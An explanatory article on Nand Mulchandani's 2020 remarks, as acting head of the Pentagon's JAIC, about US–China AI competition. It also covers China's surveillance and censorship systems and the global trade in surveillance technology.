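# Nand Mulchandani on US–China AI competition and authoritarian uses of AI

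## Who is Nand Mulchandani, and why was he asked about China in 2020?

Nand Mulchandani is a software entrepreneur who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) for four months in 2020 and became the CIA's first chief technology officer two years later. The JAIC's job was to speed up the US military's adoption of AI, so its head was a natural person to ask whether China had pulled ahead. He said, roughly, that China led in surveillance and censorship while the United States led in the military uses that mattered most.

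Mulchandani studied computer science and mathematics at Cornell and started out working on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run, at Sun Microsystems. He then co-founded the software companies Oblix, Determina and ScaleXtreme, which Oracle, VMware and Citrix later bought, according to the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford University. When he joined the JAIC in 2019 as its first chief technology officer, he had spent more than 25 years in Silicon Valley, according to the JAIC (2022). His background in business software, security and cloud computing shows in how he talked about AI. He told reporters in September 2020 that AI is "just tech" and that the Pentagon's problem was learning to buy and run software at scale.

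The JAIC's first director, the Air Force general Jack Shanahan, left in June 2020, according to a JAIC timeline (2020). The technology site VentureBeat put the handover in May, apparently by mistake. Mulchandani stood in as director while the Pentagon waited for the Senate to confirm another three-star officer. The Marine general Michael Groen took over on October 1, as MeriTalk reported in *Gen. Groen Takes Over as New JAIC Chief*, and Mulchandani returned to his job as chief technology officer, which he handed over in March 2022. The CIA (2022) announced his appointment on April 29 that year. He stepped down in June 2025 but stayed on as an adviser to the agency. His latest announced post is a visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution for 2025–26.

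### What the JAIC did

The Pentagon set up the JAIC in June 2018 to bring its scattered AI programs together, and the office began work that December. Tadjdeh wrote in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out* that the office aimed to get "a spark going", usually with a prototype, and then hand the product to another part of the military that could use it widely. After two years, Tadjdeh counted 30 projects in six areas. According to MeriTalk, Mulchandani listed five of these in July 2020 as combat operations, troop health, the Pentagon's business processes, protection against threats, and logistics, which covered predicting when equipment would need repair. The sixth and newest was information warfare, which included cyber operations.

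The JAIC was a small office by Pentagon standards. Congress gave it $242 million for fiscal year 2020, and the department asked for $290 million for 2021, Inside Defense reported. But it was growing fast. Shanahan had expected its budget to more than double from 2019, according to Federal News Network, and FedScoop quoted Greg Allen, the JAIC's head of strategy, recalling that it had begun as "really just an idea and a handful of people". Outside companies did much of the development work. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer and Mulchandani's boss, said in September 2020 that more than 120 companies were working on JAIC projects as contractors or subcontractors.

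The early projects, which included tracking wildfires and predicting engine failures, had little to do with combat. One example is Project Salus, which the JAIC began in March 2020 with US Northern Command and the National Guard. The Guard was helping with the COVID-19 response and had no way to forecast where water, medicine or other supplies would run short. In a Defense Department news story preserved on MilitarySpot as *U.S. Leads in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Mulchandani said Salus pulled 40 to 50 streams of data onto one platform and ran about as many AI models on them to predict the shortages.

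In 2020 the JAIC shifted its spending toward warfighting. Mulchandani said in July that it was spending more on joint warfighting than on its five other areas combined, though he gave no budget figures, as FedScoop (2020) noted. Earlier that year the JAIC had awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a warfighting contract worth up to $800 million over several years, more than three times the office's annual budget.

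In practice, "warfighting" work was often less dramatic than the word suggests. For example, the JAIC was developing the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant with the Army and the Marine Corps for the people who coordinate artillery and air support, who have to follow 10 to 15 chat windows at once. The assistant used natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with written and spoken language, to condense the messages, put them in order and highlight the important ones. A person still read the screen and made the decision. Mulchandani described the project this way in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020). He liked to play down the glamor of the JAIC's work in general, and joked that September that it sometimes turned into the "joint data and plumbing center".

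Some of the JAIC's work was for combat. Shanahan had said shortly before retiring that the military was about to test its first "lethal" AI. Mulchandani called that project the warfighting mission's "flagship product", and CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, picked it out as the news of his July briefing. Mulchandani confirmed that many JAIC products would go into weapons systems, but said that none would be autonomous weapons for now and that the office was still bound by Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons systems. The directive requires an elaborate review of any automated system that might kill people. Officials can still approve such a system after the review, so the directive is not the ban on killer robots that people often take it for.

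The Pentagon later folded the JAIC into a larger Chief Digital and AI Office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to an announcement on the trade site Soldier Systems, on the same page as *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026).

### Why China came up

On July 20, 2017, the Chinese government published a strategy for taking the lead in AI by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Less than two months later, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia meant to pursue the technology too. China's plan is not evidence that any country led in 2020, but it gave Washington a date to worry about. Gen. John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remembered hearing around 2015 that China would be ahead even sooner, by 2020. Washington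 also worried about weapons. While Shanahan still ran the JAIC, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he believed China was selling lethal autonomous drones, a remark that VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* noted at the time.

By the summer of 2020, there were enough press reports of a Chinese lead in AI that the Pentagon wanted to respond. The Washington Times (2020) described Mulchandani's July briefing as officials "pushing back" against those reports, so he may not have waited for a reporter to raise the subject. Several outlets quote the same long, polished sentences about China from that day, which read much more like a prepared statement than an answer to a question.

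Reporters were also thinking about Google. The company had been a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to pick out objects and track possible targets in drone video that analysts would otherwise have to watch themselves. Thousands of Google employees protested, many because they thought it was an unethical use of their work, and in 2018 the company chose not to renew the contract. It also pledged not to build autonomous weapons.

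This quarrel between an American company and its staff mattered for competition with China because the Pentagon relied on commercial AI. In Breaking Defense's *China Is Not Ahead Of US On AI* (2020), Mulchandani said the department was mostly "absorbing and wielding" commercial technology rather than building it from scratch. If America's strength in AI lies in its companies, and they can refuse to take part, the military may not be able to use that strength. In another version of its report, the Congressional Research Service listed some AI companies' ethical objections to working with the Defense Department among the obstacles to military AI.

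Mulchandani replied that the refusals were mostly over. In July he said the JAIC had contracts with all the major technology and AI companies, "including Google". He had an interest in saying so, but an analysis published the day before by the research group Tech Inquiry gave his claim some independent support. It showed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft held thousands of contracts with the Pentagon and federal law enforcement. Mulchandani was also better suited to make this case than Shanahan, whose decades in uniform and time in charge of Maven had not helped him in Silicon Valley.

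VentureBeat's report on the July briefing, *The Pentagon's AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition, and China*, wrongly calls the JAIC the creator of Project Maven. The mistake still circulates, probably because Shanahan led both. Maven was a separate team called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and Shanahan directed it before he led the JAIC, according to his biography at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The mistake matters because it suggests that Google had stopped working with the JAIC, when the two were working together in 2020. After Google left Maven, the project continued with Palantir and other companies, as Stratton and Kehrt reported, and Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment has since called it "America's most important military AI program".

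### Facial recognition, training data and the Great Firewall

Most of what Mulchandani said about China concerned two uses of AI, identifying people on video and censoring text.

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video frame with stored images of faces, either to confirm a person's identity or to find out who they are. The second use is the one that matters for surveillance, since it can identify a stranger in a crowd. The Defense Department's *AI and the DIB Roadmap* gives facial recognition as a standard example of machine learning. The software learns the differences between faces from a large number of examples, without anyone writing rules for telling them apart.

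Those examples are the training data, and they limit what the finished system can do. If the data are inaccurate, the system will have flaws. Laperruque (2024), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in testimony on AI that a system trained on a selective or unrepresentative sample can also go wrong, even when every item in the sample is correct. So it was relevant that Mulchandani, describing China's facial recognition in July, said it was "trained on Chinese video gathered from their systems". A government that films its streets on a huge scale is collecting the examples needed to train a system for watching those streets. The same examples would be much less useful for, say, sorting radio messages about artillery.

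China's system for filtering and blocking internet content is commonly called the Great Firewall. Censors can block a whole foreign website without AI, but automated analysis of Chinese text can help them with the harder task of finding forbidden opinions in a constant stream of new posts.

### Where he spoke, and what survives

Almost everything he said about China in 2020 that is still on record comes from these occasions.

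| Date | Setting | His role |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2020 | Press briefing at the Pentagon, his first | Acting director of the JAIC |
| September 10, 2020 | Press briefing at the Pentagon, with Col. Brad Boyd, the JAIC's head of warfighting operations, and Jane Pinelis, its head of testing and evaluation | Acting director of the JAIC |
| October 15, 2020 | Politico AI Summit, an online conference run by Politico (2020) | Chief technology officer of the JAIC |

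Mulchandani also made smaller appearances. He sat on a panel at a VentureBeat conference in July, which Biometric Update's *The Terminator?* (2020) covered, and took part in a live discussion on August 25, which the Institute for Security and Technology announced in *Virtual Event and Live Q&A with Mr. Nand Mulchandani* (2020). The September briefing took place during the week of a larger Pentagon AI symposium, and Deasy addressed the symposium on the day of the briefing, as Vergun (2020) reported in *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative*.

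No official transcript of either briefing appears to be online, but both were filmed. The 55-minute July video is in the military's media archive as DVIDS's *Acting Director of Artificial Intelligence Discusses DOD's AI Initiatives* (2020). The September video is about ten minutes longer and appears alongside the official news story, the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020). Readers who want a written account have to rely on stories like that one and on the reporters who listened to the briefings.

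The published accounts of Mulchandani's remarks mostly agree. The Defense Department's July story quotes him as saying that China's military and police have "the world's most advanced capabilities" in certain areas. Breaking Defense quotes the same sentence without "most". The Washington Times quotes him as saying "AP applications", where he surely said "AI", and misnames his office the Joint Article Intelligence Center. For September, the Defense Department's story is the weaker source on China. It paraphrases him as saying that China was using AI in "erecting" the Great Firewall, which is older than the current wave of AI. Breaking Defense quotes him directly as referring only to "Great Firewall content filtering", which makes more sense.

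The record for October is the thinnest of the three. MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov both covered his appearance and gave his title correctly, but they focused on his remarks about trust in AI and partnerships with other countries. The main source on China is Politico's *Artificial Intelligence Cold War on the horizon* (2020), published the next day, which reports his doubts about Beijing's attempts to join civilian and military technology. It paraphrases him rather than quoting him, and still calls him the acting director, two weeks after Groen had taken the job.

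## Did he think China was ahead of the United States in AI?

Mulchandani did not think China was ahead of the United States in AI overall, except in surveillance and censorship. He also thought that asking who led in AI as a whole was a poor question.

### One use at a time

Mulchandani told reporters in September 2020 that it was hard to call a country ahead or behind in AI "in aggregate" because "AI is not a monolithic single piece of technology." According to Breaking Defense, he added that you have to compare individual technologies. Software that recognizes faces, software that condenses chat messages for artillery staff and software that predicts engine failures share some methods, but they need different data and serve different customers, so a country can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other two.

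He had put the same view more formally in July, when The Washington Times quoted him as saying that leadership in military AI is "inherently application specific and context specific". He doesn't seem to have explained "context specific" that day, but his later remarks about data suggest he meant that a system that works well on the streets of Shanghai may work badly elsewhere. On that view, even the claim that China leads in facial recognition is too broad.

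Mulchandani said China led in facial recognition for surveillance and in text analysis for censorship, which he attributed to the two countries' laws and priorities. He said the United States led in the applications that senior Pentagon officials expected to affect the balance of military power. He expected that advantage to last, though he called the competitors "formidable" and said the United States must not slow down.

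This view is sensible but hard to test. The Pentagon itself decided which uses were most important, and Mulchandani doesn't appear to have published a list of them with an estimate of where each country stood. A country that ranks the uses will tend to put its own strengths near the top. Chinese leaders, who care greatly about domestic control, would probably rank them differently. Mulchandani also made the kind of aggregate comparison he had warned against when he said in the same September briefing that the United States was still ahead of China in "sophistication and breadth". Breaking Defense took him to mean the uses that matter most in war, which is probably right, but breadth is still a claim about many uses at once.

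### Talent, companies and combat data

Mulchandani thought the United States led mainly because of its companies. He said he would argue "any day of the week" that the country had the best talent, industry, partners and technology, and that the Defense Department had access to all of it. American companies had spent heavily on AI for everyday purposes such as targeting online advertising. The Pentagon could adopt the results for much less than it would cost to do the research itself. In the Department of Defense story on the briefing, the only contrast he draws with China's surveillance work is that "our focus is on partnership with American industry".

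Col. Brad Boyd, a colleague of Mulchandani's who ran warfighting operations, said that for military purposes "frankly we have the best data sets in the world", after 19 years of continuous combat. But he also said the department left "a lot of data on the floor", generating it without collecting and organizing it. Data that isn't kept can't be used to train AI, so the advantage Boyd described was only a potential one.

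Many AI systems learn from examples that someone has labeled with the right answer, such as a video frame with a box around each truck. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing, said China got its labels largely by "brute force", with great numbers of people marking data by hand, while the JAIC was working with universities and companies to automate the job. Her point is mainly about cost and speed, since hand-made labels can be very good, and a government willing to pay for enough of them may not be at much of a disadvantage.

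### Why data on Chinese citizens only goes so far

At the Politico conference in October, Mulchandani said that the militaries and countries with the best datasets "will develop the best AI", according to MeriTalk. He said that China's data advantage in facial recognition "is on Chinese citizens", although China's enormous population and few limits on collecting data about it are a common argument for a Chinese lead. The United States, he said, could use datasets from partners around the world, which he called "a natural advantage" for building systems at scale.

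He had made the technical point behind this in July, at the VentureBeat conference. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Requires Diverse Image Data* (Lopez, 2020) reports that Mulchandani described a single system that the military trains on a dataset that doesn't represent "global terrain" or the variety of human faces, and then deploys worldwide. The system will do worse where the terrain or faces differ from those in its training data.

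A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the military trains a model to find trucks in drone video, using only desert footage. The model misses 2 of every 100 trucks in deserts and 20 of every 100 in forests, so if it meets equal numbers in each, it misses 11 in 100 on average. Doubling the desert footage might halve the desert misses, but that would lower the average only to 10.5. A much smaller batch of forest footage from an ally might cut the forest misses from 20 to 8, which would lower the average to 5.

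The same is true of facial recognition. China's data suit police who watch only Chinese cities almost perfectly, but would be much less useful to a Chinese army trying to recognize people abroad. Lopsided data have caused failures in practice. Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race* gives the example of a Google photo app that was trained almost entirely on pictures of white people and tended to misidentify other people as non-human.

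The argument has merit, but the part about the United States rested partly on hope. The 13 countries in the new AI Partnership for Defense were working on shared principles at the time, and a friendly government may still refuse to provide pictures of its citizens. The same reasoning counts against Boyd's combat data. Much of it came from Afghanistan, Iraq and other wars against insurgents, so it may be a poor guide to a naval war in the western Pacific.

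### Robert Work's six parts

Six months after Mulchandani's Politico appearance, Robert Work compared the two countries more systematically. Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology. At a Pentagon briefing on April 9, 2021, he agreed that AI was "not a single technology". Mulchandani had divided it by use, but the commission had divided it into six ingredients and asked which country was ahead in each. The table gives Work's answers from Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

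| Part | Ahead | Work's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | Attracts the best people worldwide, but could lose them through bad immigration policy |
| Hardware | United States | Would fall behind if China seized Taiwan's chip factories |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up in five to ten years |
| Data | China | Has a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Applications | China | Slightly ahead in putting them to use at scale |
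| Integration | China | Has a coherent national strategy for combining the parts |

Although each country led in three areas, the commission thought the United States was ahead overall because the areas it led in, talent, hardware and algorithms, were so central. Work clarified this after a reporter took the opening remarks to mean that China was "way ahead".

So Work mostly agreed with Mulchandani about which country was ahead. But he gave China the lead in applications and integration, the stages at which a country puts technology to use. If he was right, the United States was better at making AI and China was better at deploying it. That would weaken Mulchandani's case, which depended on the Pentagon being good at adopting what companies made. Work also gave China the lead in data without asking whom the data were about, so Mulchandani's point about Chinese citizens is a fair reply.

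In his surviving remarks on China from 2020, Mulchandani talked about talent, companies and data but hardly mentioned chips. This now looks like the biggest omission, because advanced models need huge amounts of computing power. An advocate quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* calls computing power the single most important input to winning.

Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, Mulchandani's successor, was at the same briefing. When a reporter mentioned that Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair and Google's former chief executive, put the American lead at about two years, Groen wouldn't give a number. He said that measuring advantage in a field like this was "a very difficult undertaking".

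Groen is better known for calling China "danger close", a military term for fire that will land near your own troops. He meant that China's target date for dominating AI was near, though the Defense One headline makes the remark sound like an estimate of China's position in the race. The target was 2030, and Pentagon officials were already drawing up budgets that ran to 2027. "You know, to a Marine, that's danger close," he said. The short timeline is a good reason to hurry, but the remark doesn't contradict Mulchandani, who had also said the competition left no time to slow down.

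### Did the military have what the companies had?

Mulchandani claimed that the Pentagon had access to all of America's AI. Breaking Defense asked, "Does it, really?" and pointed out that even companies happy to work with the military had often found the bureaucracy a nightmare. Mulchandani thought this was out of date. Lopez reports that in July he had said the JAIC was working with startups of as few as seven people, and that the environment for direct work with companies "has never been better".

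A contract is only the first step, though. Groen, complaining about progress, said the military might still be flying hard drives to remote bases because that was more efficient than connecting its networks. Commercial AI also fits some military problems badly. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, told Defense One that companies' algorithms were "incredible" but tended to suit problems with balanced data, such as telling cats from dogs. A soldier may need to find a missile launcher when the enemy has only one or two.

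The most damaging evidence comes from Mulchandani himself. In 2022 he and his predecessor, Jack Shanahan, wrote *Software-Defined Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report blames the Defense Department's "massive bureaucracy" for its trouble replacing old technology regularly, as successful companies do. Magnuson's review, also titled *Software-Defined Warfare*, quotes the report's judgment that the department was "lagging woefully behind the commercial software industry's state of the art". In a DefenseScoop article, also titled *Software-defined warfare*, Mulchandani and Shanahan granted that many people consider the US military the best in the world, but called it "industrial-age" and "hardware-centric".

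His 2022 criticism of the Pentagon doesn't strictly contradict what he said in 2020, because the Pentagon can be far behind Google and still ahead of the Chinese military. But in 2020 he had attributed the American lead to adopting commercial technology, and two years later he described the Pentagon as bad at adopting it. He also seems to have become less confident. In July 2020 he expected the military advantage to last, while CSIS's *Report Launch*, the announcement for the report's launch, warns that continued American dominance is "not a guaranteed outcome". The occasion probably explains part of the difference, since in 2020 he was speaking for the Pentagon in response to press reports of a Chinese lead, and in 2022 he was arguing for reform.

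The problem continued after he left government. The Atlantic Council's *Software-defined warfare* (2025) says the United States leads in commercial technology such as AI and low-cost drones, but that its defense institutions "are not built to adopt these innovations quickly".

### What he said at the CIA and afterwards

At the CIA, Mulchandani talked less about which country was ahead than about what they were competing over. The Record reported that his boss, William Burns, had told lawmakers that technology was "the main arena" for competition with China, and had cited the new post of chief technology officer as a sign of how seriously the agency took it.

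Mulchandani gave his first interview in the job to the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, in an episode released on March 9, 2023 (CIA, 2023). He called technology a "new battlefield" and said the agency was going through a "gigantic pivot" around China and technology. He also repeated, more strongly, an argument he had made at the Pentagon, saying that in technology "we are nothing without the private industry", according to the CIA transcript.

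He repeated the battlefield line that month in Fast Company's *The CIA’s CTO and deputy director explain the future of spying*, an interview at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. When the interviewer asked what it would mean for China to send weapons to Russia, David Cohen, the agency's deputy director, said the worry was ordinary weapons and ammunition, and that there wasn't "a big tech angle". Mulchandani disagreed slightly, saying that drones had been important in the war in Ukraine and that Chinese drones had "a lot of AI capabilities". So by 2023 he was crediting China with useful AI in a military product, which he hadn't done in the surviving quotations from 2020. He didn't say whether it was better than the American equivalent.

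In 2024 he applied his view of countries to companies, expecting the lead to keep changing hands. He told Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, that the CIA was trying practically all the leading language models, including open-source ones, because "models are leapfrogging one another with each new release".

The other 2024 interviews add less about China. *Intelligence in the Age of AI with new CTO of the CIA* (Mulchandani, Casado and Harris, 2024) covers how AI affects offense and defense. In Metis Strategy's *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security* (2024), which also covered competition with China, Mulchandani admitted that the CIA hadn't engaged with the technology industry "as deeply as we needed to". This fits poorly with his earlier claim that the government had access to everything American companies made, though the CIA and the Pentagon are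 different customers.

He gave another interview between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and the inauguration. An online version, *CIA's First CTO Nand Mulchandani and the Trump Transition*, reads like a reworded copy of someone else's article, so its sentences are best taken as paraphrase. In this version, he expected the focus on China and technology to survive the change of president and worried that few people in Washington had a background like his.

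He seems to have said very little in public about China since then, and he doesn't appear to have updated his 2020 comparison in 2025 or 2026. In his June 2025 farewell message, in FedScoop's *Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA*, he wrote about technology "eating the world" but not about which country is ahead. The Hoover Institution announced that his fellowship would include work on preventing "strategic technical surprise", which suggests he still worried about rivals getting ahead unnoticed.

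### The gap in 2026

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the Washington Examiner that people used to put China's most advanced AI about seven months behind America's. Schmidt's 2021 estimate of two years was a personal judgment about the whole field, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap seems to have narrowed.

A lead of a few months in AI gives a military little advantage if it is slow to adopt new models. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead, but the Pentagon takes sixteen months to put a new model into service and the Chinese military takes nine. The two militaries would then get equally good models on the same day. Mahmood pointed out that Chinese developers have also reduced the American companies' lead by training their own models on the answers of American ones.

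Public assessments of Chinese military AI are much vaguer. The commission behind the Atlantic Council report judged that manufacturing strength and a focus on AI and other software had let Beijing "rapidly advance its defense capabilities", but it did not say by how much. Peter Modigliani, who co-wrote the report, said in Breaking Defense's *Experts warn Pentagon to embrace software-defined warfare to counter China’s military advantage* (2025) that China was outproducing the United States in ships and munitions, and "that's where software is going to be the differentiator". If he is right, the United States needs its lead in software more than it did when Mulchandani was at the JAIC.

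Mulchandani's way of comparing the countries has become fairly common. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the two countries are on different paths rather than racing to one finish line. Chan (2026) told a House committee that China's policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also finds the race too simple a picture, but it divides the leads differently from Mulchandani. It puts the United States ahead in software and in agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and China ahead in "physical AI", which covers machines such as robots. Militaries want both kinds of AI, and physical AI includes some drones, so a Chinese lead there would be hard to classify as surveillance and censorship.

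## What did he say about surveillance, censorship and China's AI exports?

Mulchandani said that the American military could build surveillance and censorship systems like China's but didn't, because of American law and values. In the published accounts, Defense Secretary Mark Esper, not Mulchandani, made the charge that China was exporting such technology.

### The July 8 argument

He began by conceding that China's "military and police authorities" "undeniably" led the world in "unregulated facial recognition for universal surveillance" and in analyzing Chinese text for censorship. But VentureBeat and The Washington Times both quote him as saying that the American military was not "technologically incapable of developing such systems". He said the military put no money into "universal surveillance and censorship systems" because the Constitution and privacy laws protected Americans' rights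 over their data, according to the Defense Department story on MilitarySpot.

He then concluded that the United States was "not behind in a race" for these uses of AI, because it did not accept that using AI "for the ends of state repression and control" was "forward progress". Only The Washington Times seems to have quoted this conclusion.

Mulchandani's claims that China was ahead and that the United States could match it if it wanted to are factual, and his claim about the Constitution is legal. His conclusion that the United States was "not behind" is mostly moral. He had just granted that China was technically ahead, so he can only have meant that the United States didn't want to do what China was doing. That is reasonable to say about a system for tracking dissidents, but it is less reassuring if building the system also makes China's AI companies better at other things.

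In September he gave reporters a shorter version, saying China had invested in "video image recognition for population control" while the Pentagon was "focused on military and warfighting capabilities", according to Breaking Defense. The Constitution doesn't appear in published accounts of that briefing, so by then he was attributing the gap to what each side wanted the technology for.

### How good were China's systems?

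China had built more surveillance than any other country. *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson 2020), a CSET report, describes several overlapping national programs. Skynet reportedly had 20 million cameras by 2018. Sharp Eyes extended coverage to the countryside, and in the city of Linyi residents could watch the feeds on their televisions and report crimes with the remote control. Police Cloud linked people's identity cards to their medical histories, hotel stays and supermarket memberships. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, a police platform flagged people for interrogation if they used WhatsApp or "too much" electricity.

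But the extent of China's surveillance doesn't prove that its technology is the best. Chinese state media claimed that Skynet could scan the whole population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. A vice president of Megvii, one of China's leading facial recognition companies, said its technology couldn't run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. Even at the claimed accuracy, scanning 1.4 billion people would produce 2.8 million errors. Peterson also reports that provinces were bad at sharing data with one another and that there was no reliable count of how many cameras had facial recognition.

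So Mulchandani was probably right if he meant that China had the most extensive working systems. His next sentence, about what the United States could build, suggests he didn't mean that China's software was better than anything an American company could write, a claim that would be harder to defend.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* later made a related point in the Journal of Democracy. It accepts that AI helps rulers identify opponents and scare people out of speaking, at least in the short run, but argues that its promise to predict and prevent dissent on a large scale is overstated. It calls this the "panopticon bluff", after the prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Even unreliable cameras can get a government a lot of obedience if people think they work.

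### What American law prevents

Mulchandani's legal claim is broadly right. Peterson explains that American government agencies generally need a warrant or something similar to collect surveillance data, and that companies are expected to withhold personal data from the government unless it has one. In China, the police ministry reports on its surveillance only to the top party leadership, and companies can't plausibly refuse the government's requests for data.

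However, he compared China's military and police with the American military alone. The FBI and local police departments, the American counterparts of China's police, did use facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the FBI and other agencies for withholding information on how they used a facial recognition database of millions of Americans, according to Space War's *Watchdog sues FBI over facial recognition secrecy*. Peterson, a critic of China, also objected to the lack of legal accountability for American police who use the technology. This is not universal surveillance, but American authorities had more legal freedom to use the technology than his account suggests.

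Breaking Defense also paraphrased him as saying at the July briefing that the Defense Department can't touch surveillance data on US citizens. If he put it that strongly, he was wrong. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, collected Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. Congress ended the program after a leak made it public, which gives some support to his view that the law restrains the Pentagon, but it took years. Whether existing law is a strong enough limit came up again in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

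### The military's own biometric data

The protections he described are for Americans, but the US military has collected biometric data on many foreigners. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers used handheld devices to record the fingerprints, irises and faces of detainees, job applicants and many ordinary residents. The records went into the Automated Biometric Identification System, a Defense Department database with entries for millions of people. A soldier at a checkpoint could then find out whether the military had met someone before, even under a different name, and whether that person was on a watchlist.

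This is awkward for Mulchandani but doesn't contradict him. VentureBeat reported him as saying that the JAIC was not testing any form of facial recognition, and Breaking Defense reported him as saying that it was not investing in any. Both statements are about his own office, and other parts of the department ran the biometric database. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the American military had nothing to do with the technology.

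The military's purpose was different from China's, though. It mainly wanted to identify insurgents, for example by matching a fingerprint on a bomb to a person, and it wasn't trying to keep a ruling party in power. China's police use their systems permanently on their own citizens, partly to stop them from organizing against the government. This big difference supports what Mulchandani said about repression. It gives less support to what he said about law, because the US Constitution didn't protect Afghan villagers who had to submit to iris scans.

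### Who made the export charge?

No published account of either 2020 briefing seems to quote Mulchandani on exports. The Washington Times comes closest, paraphrasing him as saying that China and Russia were "moving forward in developing" surveillance technology and autonomous combat systems without adequate technical or ethical safeguards, but that remark is about development, not sales. Breaking Defense reports it more briefly, as a warning that the two countries weren't taking the precautions the Pentagon took. The official story on the September briefing doesn't mention exports either. Only the video of the July briefing could show that he discussed them.

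Esper did make this charge about China's exports, but he was talking mostly about weapons. At a conference in November 2019 he said that China was exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East and that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Defense One's *SecDef* called this the first time a senior defense official had said so. Advertising is weak evidence of what a drone can do. The article's example is the Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone with a machine gun, whose maker says it "autonomously performs" complex combat missions.

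The same article quotes the JAIC's Greg Allen on surveillance exports, which may have added to the confusion. In February of that year, Allen had written in a think-tank paper that China "already exports armed autonomous platforms and surveillance AI".

Esper returned to the subject in September 2020, at the Pentagon AI symposium that Mulchandani's office organized. In his *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he said the drone sales were happening "at this moment". He added that as China scaled up its surveillance technology, "we fully expect it to sell these capabilities abroad", which would help other autocratic governments move toward "digital authoritarianism".

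If he meant surveillance technology in general, this prediction was years out of date.

### How far the technology had spread

Greitens (2020) reported in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, five months before Esper's speech, that Chinese companies had sold surveillance and policing platforms to at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Greitens and a research team made the count from corporate, government and media reports in four languages. People often credit the figure to CSET because Peterson's later report repeats it.

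Greitens counted a country only if it had adopted a platform that combines data from cameras, license plate readers, criminal records and other sources in a police command center. Buying some Chinese security cameras wasn't enough. Earlier think-tank reports had found between 18 and 52 countries, while Huawei, the largest supplier, claimed more than 100 countries and regions. Huawei had a reason to exaggerate, so Greitens thought the real number was somewhere in between. CSET's *Agile Alliances* cites an estimate of over 100 countries, but that estimate includes censorship equipment and Russian sales.

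The systems range from body cameras to national camera networks. The Chinese company Yitu sold body cameras with facial recognition to police in Malaysia. Ecuador got a national network of more than 4,000 cameras that sent video to both the police and the domestic intelligence service, and Venezuela adopted a similar system with a goal of 30,000 cameras, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

Greitens found that countries were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance technology if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. The first finding partly supported Washington, which tended to assume that Beijing was pushing the technology for strategic reasons. The Philippines fit both patterns. During a visit by Xi Jinping in 2018, its government agreed to a 12,000-camera system, built with Huawei, that was meant to cut crime by 15 percent. A Chinese state bank would lend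 nearly all of the roughly $400 million cost. Philippine legislators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data.

Greitens also found that a country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it bought a Chinese platform. France and Germany had such projects, and so did Laos and Saudi Arabia. There was almost no good evidence on whether the systems reduced crime or whether they damaged democracy.

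### China's exports and America's

Beraja, Kao and colleagues have since published the most detailed numbers, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They began with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then searched for deals by every company in that report and by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them, which yielded 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 across 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones.

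China was the largest exporter, but the United States was close behind. The table covers buyers among the world's 100 largest economies.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export deals | 238 | 211 |
| Countries sold to | 83 | 57 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

To check whether China is simply good at exporting high technology of all kinds, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Other exporters were about 36 percentage points less likely to export surveillance AI to a given country than to export one of the other technologies there. China was about 12 points more likely to do so, a difference of 47 points from other exporters. The United States ranked second, far behind China.

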